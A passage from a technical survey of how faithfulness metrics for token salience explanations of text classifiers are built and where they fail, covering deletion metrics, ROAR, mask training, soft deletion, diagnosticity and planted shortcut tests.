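| Top two tokens | Without them | Comprehensiveness | Only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deeply, moving | "a slow but film": 0.30 | 0.65 | "deeply moving": 0.97 | −0.02 |
| moving, film | "a slow but deeply": 0.40 | 0.55 | "moving film": 0.93 | 0.02 |
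| but, film | "a slow deeply moving": 0.90 | 0.05 | "but film": 0.55 | 0.40 |

The first method scores better on both metrics here, but a highlight can also score well on one and badly on the other. In the toy model where either of two insults is enough for a verdict of "toxic", highlighting one insult gives a comprehensiveness of 0, because the other insult still produces the verdict. The sufficiency is also 0, which is perfect. In the toy model where both tokens are necessary, highlighting one of them gives a perfect comprehensiveness of 1, but the sufficiency is also 1, which is the worst possible score.

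The results depend on k as well. DeYoung and colleagues set k to the average number of tokens that people had marked in each dataset, but a model may need more or fewer tokens than a person. They therefore also averaged over several values of k, an idea they took from research on images. For comprehensiveness, this area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) is

AOPC = 1/(|B| + 1) · Σₖ [p(x) − p(x without rₖ)], for k = 0, …, |B|

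where rₖ holds the top 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens, and |B| = 5 is the number of these steps. At k = 0 nothing has gone yet, so that term is zero. The formula for sufficiency is analogous.

The average depends on the order in which the tokens are deleted. Suppose a method ranks "moving" first, "deeply" second and "slow" third, and the probability drops to 0.45 after the first deletion, drops to 0.30 after the second and rises to 0.40 after the third. It rises at the last step because "slow" counted against the film. The falls from the original 0.95 are 0.50, 0.65 and 0.55, which average 0.425 when the zero fall before any deletion is included. Suppose another method ranks "deeply" first, "moving" second and "slow" third, and deleting "deeply" alone leaves 0.85. Its average is only 0.325, although both methods selected the same tokens.

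DeYoung and colleagues tested attention weights, the plain gradient and LIME this way, with random scores for comparison. These are the averages for three of the datasets, with comprehensiveness first and sufficiency second.

| Scores from | Film reviews | Fact checking | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129, 0.097 | 0.037, 0.122 | 0.105, 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142, 0.112 | 0.059, 0.136 | 0.180, 0.472 |
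| LIME | 0.187, 0.093 | 0.212, 0.014 | 0.437, 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058, 0.330 | 0.034, 0.122 | 0.081, 0.487 |

Attention was barely distinguishable from random scores in fact checking, and its sufficiency was worse than random on the sentence pairs. LIME came first on both metrics in six of the seven datasets. It may be the most faithful of the three, but it also works by masking tokens, so the test repeats much of what the method does. If masked texts make the model behave oddly, LIME's scores will reflect the odd behaviour, and this will improve its results on the metric. DeYoung and colleagues offered their metrics as a starting point and said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question.

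### What holes in a text do to a model

"A slow but film" is an out-of-distribution input because the classifier never trained on anything like it. When the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.30, the model may have lost the evidence it relied on, or it may be responding badly to a broken sentence, and the metric doesn't distinguish between the two.

Unfamiliar input can greatly reduce a network's accuracy, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) found for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68 per cent of intact test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained new networks on photographs with the same kind of damage, and these reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for the task had survived the deletion,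 but the original network couldn't use it. By this measure, unfamiliar input caused about 63 of the 76 percentage points it lost.

DeYoung and colleagues compared each method with random deletion, which solves only part of the problem. This comparison accounts for the average damage from deleting a given number of tokens, but some deletions break a sentence more than others. A method that happens to select the words that hold a sentence together could beat random deletion even if the model made little use of what those words mean.

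An unfamiliar input can also make the model too confident. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the *least* important word from an input, recomputing the scores each time, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One of their models answered questions about a paragraph of text. When they reduced the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. If we treat "did" as the highlight, its sufficiency is 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which counts as an excellent score.

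Reductions like this were common. Questions shrank to an average of 2.3 words, and in a task where the model compares two sentences, the reduced sentence averaged 1.5 words. People did much worse with the reduced text. Their score on the question-answering task dropped from 81 to 32 out of 100, and when they had to choose between a reduced question and one with words removed at random, they picked each about half the time.

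Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Ordinary training rewards a model for confident, correct answers on normal text but never trains it to be unsure about fragments. In another of their examples, the question is where the Broncos practised before the Super Bowl, and the paragraph lists practice grounds for two teams. "Broncos" was the first word removed. Without it the question has no single answer, yet the model's confidence hardly changed.

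Another possible explanation is that the model largely ignored the question all along and picked out a likely-looking answer from the paragraph. In that case, the low score for "Broncos" is faithful, and the fault lies in the model. Feng and colleagues take this view of "Broncos". People find the reduced question meaningless, but this shows only that the highlight is implausible, not whether it is faithful. We can't determine from a deletion test alone whether "did" was enough for the model on normal questions or whether the model is confident about almost any fragment.

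Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that deletion metrics have a problem but disagree about what it is. In their view, it is clear why a particular trained model's output fell: someone replaced some tokens, and the model responded to the change. If we ask how it would have responded had it been trained on such inputs, we are asking about a different model.

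Their own objection is that a model's response to an unfamiliar input depends on things nobody expects an explanation to reflect. They imagine a version of BERT that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To score a word, we compare the model's output on the word with its output on the mask token. But the mask token never occurred in the classifier's training data, so the output on it depends largely on the model's random starting point and the training settings. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two training runs both give "good" a 0.98 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other gives it 0.9. The comprehensiveness of "good" is then 0.48 in one run and 0.08 in the other, although both models learned the same thing about the word.

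A developer debugging a particular model wants to know about any quirk that affects how it treats real reviews, whatever the cause. A quirk that appears only on masked text has no bearing on that. A deletion score is therefore only as meaningful as the model's output on the masked text.

How the tokens are removed makes a difference.

Hase and colleagues deleted random tokens in five ways and measured how much accuracy the models lost, assuming that a larger loss means a less familiar input. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with the mask token or hid the deleted positions from the attention mechanism. Replacing embeddings with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than using the mask token. Filling the gaps with likely words from a language model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. Part of that loss may come from false evidence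 rather than unfamiliar input, because a likely word can change the meaning, as when "boring" replaces "moving".

### Retraining after the deletion

Hooker and colleagues proposed to make the damaged inputs familiar by training on them. Their procedure, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), has four steps:

1. Train a model as usual, and compute salience scores for every input in the training and test sets.
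2. In every input, replace the top-scored 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test set, and compare it with the accuracy after random replacement.

If a method finds the important parts of the input, a model retrained without those parts should perform worse than one retrained with random parts removed. On three image datasets, removing the pixels ranked highest by the plain gradient or integrated gradients (IG) did less harm than removing random pixels, at every level of deletion. The same methods had appeared to work when the model was not retrained. Two variants did far better than random: one averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and the other takes the variance of the gradients over those copies.

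The main drawback of retraining is that it tests a different model from the one whose predictions we wanted to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the deleted inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. They support the procedure with artificial data in which only four of 16 features carry a signal about the label. When features are deleted in an order that wrongly puts the other 12 first, accuracy falls quickly without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it holds until all 12 are gone.

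The same data can also support an argument against retraining. Every feature contains a shared noise term much larger than the signal, and a linear model can use the 12 features that contain no signal to cancel this noise. With only two features, x₁ = signal + noise and x₂ = noise, the best prediction is x₁ − x₂, which depends equally on both. So the original model probably did rely on the 12 features, which would explain the quick fall in accuracy. ROAR measures where a dataset holds information about the label, which can differ from what a given model used.

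Redundant tokens can also make a faithful method appear to fail. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Suppose the model relies on "great", and a faithful method identifies it as important. Once the mask token replaces "great", a new model can learn to use "liked" instead, so accuracy stays high, as if "great" had not mattered.

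Their version, Recursive ROAR, masks the top 10 per cent of tokens, retrains the model, computes new scores, masks another 10 per cent, and so on. If the salience method is faithful, "liked" should move to the top once the retrained model depends on it, and the next round will mask it. On the artificial data of Hooker and colleagues, the recursive version matched the ideal order of removal, while ordinary ROAR did not. On real hospital notes about diabetes, which are very repetitive, only the recursive version showed the gradient to be faithful.

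Madsen and colleagues applied the test to attention, the gradient, GxI and IG on eight datasets, with a BiLSTM and with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT. No method was consistently best, and each method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. IG took about 50 times as much computation as the gradient and was rarely worth it. However, the recursion makes the proxy problem worse, because from the second round on, the scores explain retrained models rather than the original. It also takes a lot of computation. Removing one token per round would be more exact but require a new model for every token, and Madsen and colleagues already considered retraining difficult for the large language models of 2021.

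Retraining can also make a good method look bad. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. The same could happen in text. If a method tends to mask the last word of positive reviews and the first word of negative ones, the new model can infer the label from the position of the mask, and its accuracy stays high even if the masked words were important.

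Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show the opposite error. In the 2026 version of their paper, they blur the map of salience scores for an image before running ROAR. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. Yet one kind of blurring improved the ROAR result in 74 of 81 comparisons, and another did so in 76. This is probably because ROAR removes pixels in connected patches when the map is blurred, which destroys more of the picture. On one dataset of bird photographs, retrained models had 71 per cent accuracy when a random half of the pixels was removed, but only 28 per cent when a random rectangle of the same area was removed.

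A better ROAR score therefore doesn't by itself show that a method is more informative about the model. Song and colleagues tested only images, and it remains to be tested whether methods that select whole phrases get a similar advantage in text.

### Training the model to accept gaps

Another fix is to train the model on texts with missing tokens before explaining it, so that the model explained is also the model tested. Hase and colleagues do this with Counterfactual Training, which adds a second copy of each text to every training batch, with the same label but only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of its tokens.

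This training lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. On texts with missing tokens, the models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones, and the method of removal hardly mattered any more. The output on a fragment is also easier to interpret, because training now pushes it towards the probability of the label given the remaining tokens.

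Mask training changed the metrics considerably. Random search, one of the methods compared, tries many random sets of tokens and keeps the one with the best score. On sentence pairs, it found sets that preserved all of the ordinary models' confidence, with an average sufficiency of −0.02, but the best sets it found in the mask-trained models averaged 0.15. This fits Feng and colleagues' observation that it is easy to find a fragment that happens to produce high confidence in an ordinary model.

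The ranking of the methods changed too. On the same task, LIME had a worse sufficiency score than Anchors in the ordinary models (0.20 against 0.12, where lower is better). Anchors is a method that looks for tokens that almost always secure the same prediction. In the mask-trained models, LIME had the better score, 0.27 against 0.31. Some of this change may be due to differences in what the two sets of models learned, but it means that a ranking obtained on ordinary models may not hold for mask-trained ones.

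Random masking in training does not guarantee that the test texts resemble those the model was trained on. A deletion metric removes the tokens with the highest scores, and a text without its most informative words may differ considerably from one with random gaps. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) leave half of each training batch intact and mask the other half at rates from 0 to 100 per cent. To check for a mismatch, they record the usual range of the network's internal activations on randomly masked texts, then test whether the activations on texts masked by salience score fall within it. This can reveal that a text is unlike the training data, but passing the test does not prove that the text is similar.

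After this check, they mask each method's top-scoring tokens in steps, recomputing the scores each time, and call the method faithful if the model does worse than with random masking. They tested nine methods on 16 datasets, and methods that work by masking were generally more faithful than gradient methods. This is better evidence for masking methods than LIME's success in ERASER, because this model was trained on masked text. But the methods and the test both mask tokens, so the result mainly shows that masking methods predict the effects of masking well.

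Madsen and colleagues also search for the masking order that gives the best faithfulness score, which is practical because their test needs no retraining. This search is reasonable if the metric is a good definition of importance, but it cannot provide evidence that it is.

However, developers have to plan for this repair. For a model that is already in use, they would have to train a second, mask-tolerant version, and they would again be testing a substitute rather than the model itself.

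### Deleting tokens in part

Soft deletion needs no new training. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, noticed that the ordinary metrics treat all the selected tokens alike and ignore the rest. They instead damage every token in proportion to its score. Let aᵢ be the score of token i on a scale from 0 to 1. Each number in the token's embedding then survives with probability

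- 1 − aᵢ for soft comprehensiveness, so that important tokens lose the most
- aᵢ for soft sufficiency, so that important tokens keep the most

and becomes zero otherwise. A token with a score of 0.8 loses about 80 per cent of its embedding in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. The rest of the calculation compares the outputs before and after, as in the ordinary metrics, and rescales the result so that higher is better for both.

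Zhao and Aletras argue that zeroing part of a token's embedding keeps the input closer to the training data than deleting the token does, because no token disappears entirely. That is plausible when only a few of the embedding's numbers are zeroed. But an embedding with most of its numbers set to zero doesn't correspond to any word, and an ordinary model has been trained on few inputs like it.

Diagnosticity measures how often a metric rates an explanation from a real salience method above one with random scores for the same text. Soft comprehensiveness had an average diagnosticity of 0.529, against 0.394 for the ordinary version, and soft sufficiency had 0.462, against 0.349. However, soft sufficiency did worse than the ordinary version on news topics, and soft comprehensiveness did worse on a reading task.

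Chance alone would favour the real method half the time, and three of the four averages are below that. Ties may account for some of the shortfall, since the measure doesn't count them as wins. Even so, the improvement is from poor to roughly chance level. Soft deletion is also flawed because methods with different average scores cause different amounts of damage, as *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) points out.

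Diagnosticity also assumes that real methods are more faithful than random scores, which is part of what the metrics are meant to test. In the ROAR experiments on images, the gradient and IG did worse than random. If random scores do better than a salience method on a metric, either the metric or the method could be flawed. To tell which, researchers need cases where they already know what the model relied on, such as models with a planted shortcut.

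## Why do faithfulness metrics rank the same methods differently?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank two highlights in opposite orders even if the model handles text with missing tokens perfectly. Comprehensiveness measures whether the model needed the highlighted tokens when it had the rest of the text, while sufficiency measures whether those tokens were enough on their own. In the two toy models, a highlight on one token fails on comprehensiveness and passes on sufficiency if either token is enough for the verdict. If both tokens are necessary, the same highlight passes on comprehensiveness and fails on sufficiency.

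Both situations can occur in a single text. Suppose a classifier's output for the review "funny, moving, touching" is

f = 0.4 · funny + 0.6 · min(1, moving + touching)

where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The full review gets an output of 1.

| Selected | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| moving | 0 | 0.4 |
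| moving, touching | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| funny, moving | 0.4 | 0 |

If two salience methods each select one word, the one that picks "funny" scores better on comprehensiveness and the one that picks "moving" scores better on sufficiency. If they each select two words, "moving, touching" scores better on comprehensiveness and "funny, moving" scores better on sufficiency. Knowing more about the classifier wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the formula is its entire computation.

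The conflict comes from interactions between tokens. If the selected tokens r contributed independently of the rest, deleting them would cost exactly what they add on their own, and the two metrics would always satisfy

comprehensiveness(r) + sufficiency(r) = f(x) − f(no tokens)

The right-hand side is the same for every highlight of a given text, so under the linearity assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg declined to endorse, a better score on one metric would always mean a better score on the other. In the table, the sum is 1 for "funny", which contributes independently, but only 0.4 for "moving", because "touching" duplicates it. In the toy model where both tokens are necessary, the sum is 2 although the output rises by only 1.

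### Disagreement in practice

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, give an example from a real classifier, a small network that reads a few neighbouring words at a time. They applied four salience methods to the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". They ranked the methods by sufficiency and by the fraction of tokens they had to delete, from most to least salient, before the predicted class changed. Leave-one-out came first by sufficiency and last by the fraction deleted, and LIME did the opposite.

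That example is a single sentence chosen as an illustration, but averages over whole datasets show similar reversals. Zhao and Aletras measured how often each of five salience methods did better than random scores. IG came first and DeepLIFT fourth on ordinary comprehensiveness, but they swapped places on soft comprehensiveness, which damages every token in proportion to its score. They also cite Atanasova and colleagues (2020) for the finding that no single salience method is consistently more faithful than the others.

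### Scoring the metrics

Chan and colleagues tried to find out which metrics deserve trust by testing the metrics themselves. Their measure, diagnosticity, is the probability that a metric F picks the more faithful of two explanations u and v:

D(F) = P(F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

To estimate it, they needed pairs of explanations in which they already knew which one was more faithful. They call this a paradox, because researchers are still arguing about how to measure faithfulness. They got around it by pairing a real method's scores with random ones and assuming that the real method is very likely the more faithful.

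They built 8,000 such pairs for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers, BERT and the small network. For each pair they randomly drew a text and one of six methods: LIME, leave-one-out, and two versions each of the plain gradient and IG. These are the averages for six metrics.

| Metric | What it measures | BERT | Small network | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-token flip | Whether deleting the top token changes the predicted class | 8% | 10% | 1 |
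| Fraction to flip | Share of tokens to delete before the class changes | 68% | 64% | 39 |
| Sufficiency | Loss of probability when only the top tokens stay | 74% | 75% | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | Loss of probability when the top tokens go | 77% | 76% | 5 |
| Correlation | Whether deleting higher-scored tokens leaves a lower probability | 67% | 71% | 87 |
| Monotonicity | Whether the probability rises as higher-scored tokens come in | 73% | 75% | 87 |

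Deleting one token rarely changes the class, so most pairs tie on the top-token flip. A tie doesn't count as a win, so the metric's 8 per cent doesn't mean that it usually favours random scores. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they combine high diagnosticity with few runs of the model.

The recommendation depends on Chan and colleagues' assumption that random scores are rarely as faithful as a real method's. They prove that their estimate differs from the true diagnosticity by at most ε, the probability that the real method is not the more faithful one in a pair. A perfect metric would rate the random scores higher whenever they were more faithful, so its measured diagnosticity would be 1 − ε, not 1. If random scores were more faithful in 23 per cent of pairs, a perfect metric would get 77 per cent, about what comprehensiveness got with BERT. We can't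 tell from the 77 per cent how much of the shortfall is due to the metric and how much to the salience methods.

Beating random scores is also a weak test. A developer usually wants to choose between two real methods, such as LIME and IG, and a metric that distinguishes both from random scores may not show which of them is better.

The choice of methods in the pairs may matter as well. LIME and leave-one-out, which both work by removing tokens, supplied about a third of the pairs that Chan and colleagues used, and this probably raised the diagnosticity of metrics that also remove tokens. Zhao and Aletras used neither method, and instead tested GxI, IG, DeepLIFT and two kinds of attention score. They found much lower diagnosticity for ordinary comprehensiveness than Chan and colleagues did on the same two datasets, also with BERT: 41 per cent against 75 on short film reviews, and 42 against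 74 on news topics.

Another likely reason for the gap is that Zhao and Aletras used normalized versions of the metrics, which set negative comprehensiveness scores to zero. If removing the method's top tokens and removing random tokens both make the model more confident, both explanations score zero and the pair is tied. Whatever the cause, the two sets of figures suggest that diagnosticity depends on the collection of explanations used to test a metric as well as on the metric itself.

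Zhao and Aletras found a related problem on a reading task, where raising the share of selected tokens from 20 to 30 per cent improved the methods' comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores but lowered the metrics' diagnosticity. A larger random selection is more likely to include informative tokens, so the metrics less often score a method's selection above a random one. Choosing the share with the best faithfulness scores would therefore make those scores less informative.

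### Choosing the winner by choosing the damage

*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) raises a more basic objection to deletion metrics, arguing that they are themselves salience methods. A deletion metric assigns importance to a set of tokens by altering them and measuring the change in output. When it deletes a single token, the result is the leave-one-out score. On this view, a good result on the metric shows only that the method being tested resembles another salience method.

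Ju and colleagues tested this with a BERT classifier of film reviews and three methods. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with words that BERT predicts are likely in that position, weighted by their probability. HEDGE scores a phrase by replacing the *other* words with padding tokens and measuring how confidently the model still classifies the text. They evaluated all three methods in three ways, with these results (higher is better).

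| Method | Delete the top words | Replace the top words with likely ones | Pad the lowest-scored words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best when the test damages the text in roughly the way the method does. The same three methods also came first when the tests were summarized by the area under the curve of the remaining probability. Unlike the others, the test in the last column uses padding and changes the lowest-scored words instead of the highest. Changing the lowest-scored words makes the test closer to one of sufficiency, so HEDGE's rise from last to first may be due as much to the difference between necessary and sufficient tokens as to the padding.

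Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such tests to compare methods. Their experiment supports this when the goal is to find the most faithful method in general. Such a comparison wrongly treats one kind of edit as the definition of importance. The measurements are still useful because they show how a model's output changes after a particular edit. For example, a developer who suspects a classifier of reacting to the name "eastwood" wants to know what happens when another name replaces it, so a test that replaces words is more relevant than one that deletes them.

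The same paper criticizes two other common tests. One compares highlights with the words that people consider important. Ju and colleagues trained BERT on a multiple-choice reading test, and it answered 65.7 per cent of the items correctly. When they blanked out the questions, it kept its original answer 64.0 per cent of the time. A faithful highlight for this model might well leave out the question, and annotators would mark it as wrong.

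The other test changes a sentence slightly and checks whether the scores stay similar. Sinha and colleagues (2021) changed fewer than 10 per cent of the words on average, without changing the model's prediction, and the rank correlation between the old and new scores dropped by more than 20 per cent for IG and LIME. They concluded that the two methods are fragile. Ju and colleagues reply that the model may have processed the new sentence differently, in which case a faithful method should give different scores. An unchanged prediction is weak evidence that the processing stayed the same, since in a task with two classes even random processing would give the same prediction half the time.

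### Scores that depend on the model

Scores are also hard to compare between models. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows, again with toy models, that the highest and lowest possible values of AOPC, the average fall in output over several deletions, depend on how each model works internally.

The two toy models with two tokens show this. If either token suffices, the output has fallen by 0 after the first deletion and by 1 after the second, whichever token goes first. Including the zero for the intact text, the average drop is (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.33. If both tokens are necessary, the average is (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67. Random salience scores on the second model therefore look twice as faithful as the best possible scores on the first. A researcher who reported that a salience method was more faithful for one classifier than for another might only have found that the classifier with the lower score relies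 on more redundant evidence.

*Normalized AOPC* proposes rescaling the score to correct for these limits, and argues that many influential comparisons across models are in doubt without this correction. The calculation takes a lot of computation, because the tokens in even a 20-token text can be removed in 20! orders, or about 2.4 billion billion. The rescaling makes scores from different models more comparable, but it doesn't address the conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency within one model.

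### Soft deletion and the number of words kept

The soft metrics have a similar flaw, which affects comparisons between methods on the same model. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Grad-ELLM*, found it when they applied the metrics to Llama and Mistral, two families of language models that generate text one token at a time. Their version either keeps a token's whole embedding or sets it all to zero. As in the original soft metrics, the probability of keeping it is the token's score sᵢ for sufficiency and 1 − sᵢ for comprehensiveness.

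They then compare the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the damage. If pⱼ is the original probability of the j-th token in the vocabulary and qⱼ is its probability after the damage, the Hellinger distance is

H = (1/√2) · √[Σⱼ (√pⱼ − √qⱼ)²]

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let H₀ be the distance when all the embeddings are zero. The metrics are

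soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H) / H₀

soft comprehensiveness = H / H₀

and higher is better for both.

On average, the number of words the sufficiency test keeps equals the sum of all the words' scores. The test therefore keeps more of the text when a method gives generally high scores, whether or not the method has identified the right words. Huang and Chan measured this for Llama on the long film reviews in the IMDb dataset.

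| Scores from | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| IG | 18 | 0.089 |
| GxI | 19 | 0.086 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |

Value Zeroing sets tokens to zero inside the model and measures how the model's internal representations change. Huang and Chan propose another method, Grad-ELLM. Random scores beat every established method, and the obvious reason is that they kept about 80 words while IG kept 18. The two sets of scores that kept the most words did best, and Value Zeroing, which kept the fewest, did worst.

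The old metrics are easy to exploit. If a method gives every token a score of 0.99, the sufficiency test keeps 99 per cent of the text, so the output barely changes. The comprehensiveness test removes 99 per cent, so the output changes about as much as it does for an all-zero input. Both results are close to 1, even though every token has the same score.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power α, chosen separately for each text and method so that the average score equals a target π:

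(1/n) · Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

Suppose one method gives three tokens the scores 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The rankings are identical, but the first method keeps 1.1 tokens on average and the second keeps 1.6. With α = 0.5, the first method's scores become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the same as the second's. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, draw 15 random versions of each damaged text, and report the area under the resulting curve.

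They ran the corrected metrics on three classification tasks and two free-text generation tasks. For the classification tasks they also ran two ordinary tests. One removes tokens and the other adds them, starting from the top of the ranking, in steps of 5 per cent. Both record how often the predicted class differs from the original. Below are the averages for Llama with 8 billion parameters, where ReAGent is a method that replaces tokens with suggestions from a second language model.

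| Scores from | Corrected soft sufficiency | Corrected soft comprehensiveness | Ordinary deletion | Ordinary insertion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.266 | 0.142 |
| GxI | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.265 | 0.144 |
| IG | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.245 | 0.153 |
| Plain gradient | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.246 | 0.152 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.286 | 0.150 |
| Attention | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.276 | 0.152 |
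| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.269 | 0.175 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.237 | 0.212 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.231 | 0.213 |

The correction fixed the worst result, since random scores now come last on sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral. No method is clearly best on that metric. The top six methods for Llama are within 0.012 of each other, and only GxI is among the best three for both models.

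The comprehensiveness results are less reassuring, because random scores still beat attention, Value Zeroing and ReAGent for Llama, and GxI and the plain gradient for Mistral. For a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they beat DeepLIFT, GxI and IG. On short film reviews, random scores ranked first of nine for Mistral and second for the smaller Llama model. Huang and Chan suggest that the methods may put the top tokens in the wrong order, or that the models may need more context than a few top tokens provide, but they leave open which explanation is right.

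Grad-ELLM multiplies each token's attention weight by the content attention passes on from that token and by the gradient of the output with respect to the attention layer. It then adds up the results and drops negative totals. It has the best average corrected comprehensiveness on all three models, but there are several reasons to discount this result.

- **The layers.** Grad-ELLM combines scores from several layers of the model. Huang and Chan tried 1, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers and kept whichever number did best for each dataset and model, as measured by the same two metrics. The other methods mostly ran with default settings, and IG used only 16 points along its path, fewer than the 20 to 300 that its inventors had found usually sufficient. Grad-ELLM's lead for Mistral is 0.520 to 0.517, which is small enough for the selection alone to explain.
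- **One dataset.** For the smaller Llama model, the comprehensiveness scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, run from 1.56 to 2.40, while no score on the other four tasks exceeds 0.82. A score above 1 means that partial damage changed the output more than an all-zero input did. BoolQ therefore dominates the average. Over the other four tasks, Value Zeroing and attention lead with 0.57, Grad-ELLM comes fourth with 0.55, and random scores drop to eighth place.
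- **A change in the test.** Damaging a token also changes how the model distributes its attention. In a further experiment, Huang and Chan saved the attention weights from the intact text and reused them on the damaged text. Under this version of corrected comprehensiveness, Grad-ELLM fell from first to seventh of nine for the smaller Llama model.

Grad-ELLM also comes seventh on ordinary insertion for both Llama and Mistral. Huang and Chan acknowledge that it is not the best method under every metric. They explain that it spreads its scores over many tokens, which suits the soft metrics, while small errors in the order of the top tokens lower its results on tests that use only the ranking. They argue that the corrected metrics don't simply favour evenly spread scores, since random scores are the most evenly spread and do badly. Random scores do badly on sufficiency, but on comprehensiveness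 they are in the middle of the table.

The correction is still worth making because it removes one known bias that made the old comparison unfair. Even after it, the metrics disagree, although they all keep or remove equal amounts of text.

### What would validate a metric

To show that a metric measures faithfulness, a researcher needs to test it on explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Establishing their faithfulness requires either a metric that works or independent knowledge of which tokens the model relied on. Researchers lack that knowledge for ordinary models, which is why they want salience methods. Comparing metrics with each other doesn't solve the problem, because metrics that agree may share an error. Agreement between salience methods proves little for the same reason.

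When attention does worse than random scores on comprehensiveness, as in Huang and Chan's experiments, either attention or the metric could be at fault. Diagnosticity requires the assumption that real methods beat random scores. Under that assumption the metric must be at fault, whereas someone who trusts the metric has to conclude that attention is.

Chan and colleagues suggest that future work test metrics on models simple enough to read, such as linear regression. Testing on a linear model would expose a metric that fails even in the easiest case. But it can't show whether comprehensiveness or sufficiency is the better metric, because tokens contribute independently in a linear model, so the two metrics always agree. They do disagree on a readable model with interactions, such as the "funny, moving, touching" classifier, but its formula doesn't show which metric is right. Someone who knows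 a model completely can tell which tokens it ignores and what any edit would do, but must still decide whether "important" should mean necessary or sufficient.

Some researchers construct inputs for which the correct answer is less disputed. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart et al., 2024) joins sentences from different classes into a "textual mosaic", for example a positive and a negative review. Scores for the positive class should then fall mainly on the positive sentence. The paper compared six salience methods on three sentence classification tasks and found IG best overall, considering both faithfulness and the computation required. This test doesn't require deleting tokens, but it assumes that the model found its evidence for a class in the sentence of that class, which is likely for an accurate classifier but not certain. A mosaic is also an unusual input, and the test can't show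 whether a method picked the right words *within* the sentence.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) keeps the idea of diagnosticity but edits models instead of using random scores as the unfaithful example. The difference between a faithful and an unfaithful explanation therefore comes from a deliberate change to the model. However, the explanations it tests are in ordinary language, so its results don't show which metric to use for token scores.

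## Can a planted shortcut reveal which methods work?

If researchers build a cue into the training data and confirm that the model uses it, they know some of the tokens the model relies on. They can then check whether a salience method finds those tokens, without deleting any or asking people which words should matter. Bastings and colleagues developed a protocol for doing this with text classifiers. It is meant for a developer who suspects that a classifier has learned a shortcut and needs a method that would expose it.

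### Planting the cue

The protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single token that fixes the label.
2. Add texts containing the shortcut to a real dataset, and label them by the shortcut, whatever the text says. Make a separate test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and a second model of the same design on the original data.
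4. Check that the first model uses the shortcut.
5. Run each salience method on the test texts.
6. Measure how close to the top of each ranking the shortcut tokens come.

The shortcuts consist of invented tokens, written here as #0 and #1. No real text contains them, so nothing in the original data contradicts the rule. Bastings and colleagues used three types:

- **Single token.** #0 means class 0 and #1 means class 1.
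- **Token in context.** #0 and #1 fix the label only if a further invented token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and whichever comes first fixes the label.

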